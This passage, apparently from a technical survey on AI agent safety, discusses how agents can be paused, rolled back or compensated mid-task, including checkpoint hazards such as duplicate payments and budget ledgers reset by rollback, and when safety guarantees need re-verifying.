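A software agent that stops partway through a task may leave work half done. If it is moving 50 from one account to another and stops after the withdrawal, neither account has the money. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) counts an agent's execution as reliable only if it never leaves such unintended side effects, whether or not the task succeeds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility to include reversing an agent's actions, as well as pausing, redirecting and stopping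 the agent.

According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), how to adapt safety concepts such as Simplex to language-model agents is an open question. For the transfer, the terminal set would contain the states in which the money is in one account or the other. A filter would allow the withdrawal only after finding a plan that ends in one of those states, either by making the deposit or by returning the money. An ordinary program would have to carry out that plan, since the fallback can't rely on the language model it protects against. The plan would also depend on the bank accepting the second request, and few remote services promise to accept every future request. A racing car's filter, by contrast, can rely on a model of tyres and motors.

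Undoing earlier actions is another possible fallback. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

Of 536 tools that agents can use through 20 servers, 333 were labelled as making no change that needs undoing. Of the other 203, only 31 were in the class for exact restoration, while 115 were in the most severe class, which includes deliberately sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 were more severe and 6 less severe. The draft may therefore overstate how much an agent can undo.

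Restoring the old state can also destroy someone else's work. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file erased another person's later edit. Merging the versions preserved both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits. A safe fallback therefore has to account for what has happened since the checkpoint.

### Rolling back without forgetting

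Many checkpoint systems save only the state of the agent's own computer. If an agent updates a remote database and writes a local report about it, restoring the computer removes the report but leaves the database changed. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines local snapshots with compensating actions, which are requests that reverse the remote changes. For a database, it saves the original rows in the same transaction that changes them. In system and database administration tasks, this added only 1% to 3% to the completion time.

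Wang and colleagues note in their study of dependable long-horizon agents that compensation can itself fail. They add that retrying an action is safe only if there is evidence that it didn't happen the first time, or if repeating it has no further effect. Ding and colleagues found some form of rollback in 27 of the 435 works they reviewed. They describe reversing external effects, such as payments, as even rarer than restoring the agent's internal records.

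A rollback can cause the violation it was supposed to repair. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored state has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might request a second approval or pay both suppliers.

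A rollback could also cause a budget gate to allow overspending. If the rollback resets the gate's ledger to 0 but can't recover the 100 already spent, the gate will allow another 100. The ledger has to stay outside the rollback, and the spending it records can go down only when money is actually returned.

Zheng and colleagues' system keeps a record of past authorisations that the agent can't alter. Before a restore or merge, a checker uses this record to find every safe way to continue, or proves that none exists. They verified the finite checker with the proof assistant Lean. The checker needs a description of the remaining tool calls, their permitted orders and the results that count as finishing the task, so it suits a purchasing procedure better than open-ended research. Each verdict applies only to the record the checker examined, so the system checks again just before making the change.

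### When to verify again

A guarantee needs renewing when something it depends on changes, which may have little to do with how much time has passed. The table compares a proof about the agent's own choices, such as a Markov chain built from its answers, with a gate or filter whose proof allows the agent to propose anything:

| Change | Proof about the agent's choices | Gate or filter |
|---|---|---|
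| New weights or instructions | Verify again | Still valid |
| New memory contents | Verify again, unless the proof already allows them | Still valid if it doesn't use that memory |
| New tool | Verify again | Check that it controls everything the tool can do |
| Different behaviour in the environment | Verify again | Check the model, terminal set and fallback again |

This is why Phan and colleagues can retrain a neural controller while it is running. The decision module does not rely on either the old or the new weights being correct. Changes to the environment are harder to handle. For example, raising the subscription charge from 5 to 6 invalidates the filter's guarantee even though neither the agent nor the filter has changed.

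Sometimes the environment changes too quickly for a complete new proof. Derajić's dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), trains neural networks to estimate a robot's safe states, because calculating them exactly takes too long to repeat each time the robot observes new surroundings. In simulations and on real robots, this method avoided collisions better than simpler ones, but an estimated terminal set doesn't give the guarantee that an exact one would.

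Longer tasks can also make a fixed bound obsolete. METR reported in November 2026 that the task time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. Deployed runs may not lengthen at that rate, but if they did, a bound ten times as long as today's typical run would cover typical runs for about a year, and one a hundred times as long would cover them for about two.

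Extending an unrolled proof at that rate isn't practical when each extra step can add 50% to the solver's time, as in the Lunar Lander tests. A renewed check avoids this problem because N depends on how far the agent is from a safe stopping point, not on the length of the run. The subscription needs a four-step plan whether the agent runs for a day or a year. If the subscription came with twelve charges instead of three, the plan would need thirteen steps. Longer tasks therefore make renewed checks harder mainly if the agent leaves more work unfinished at once.
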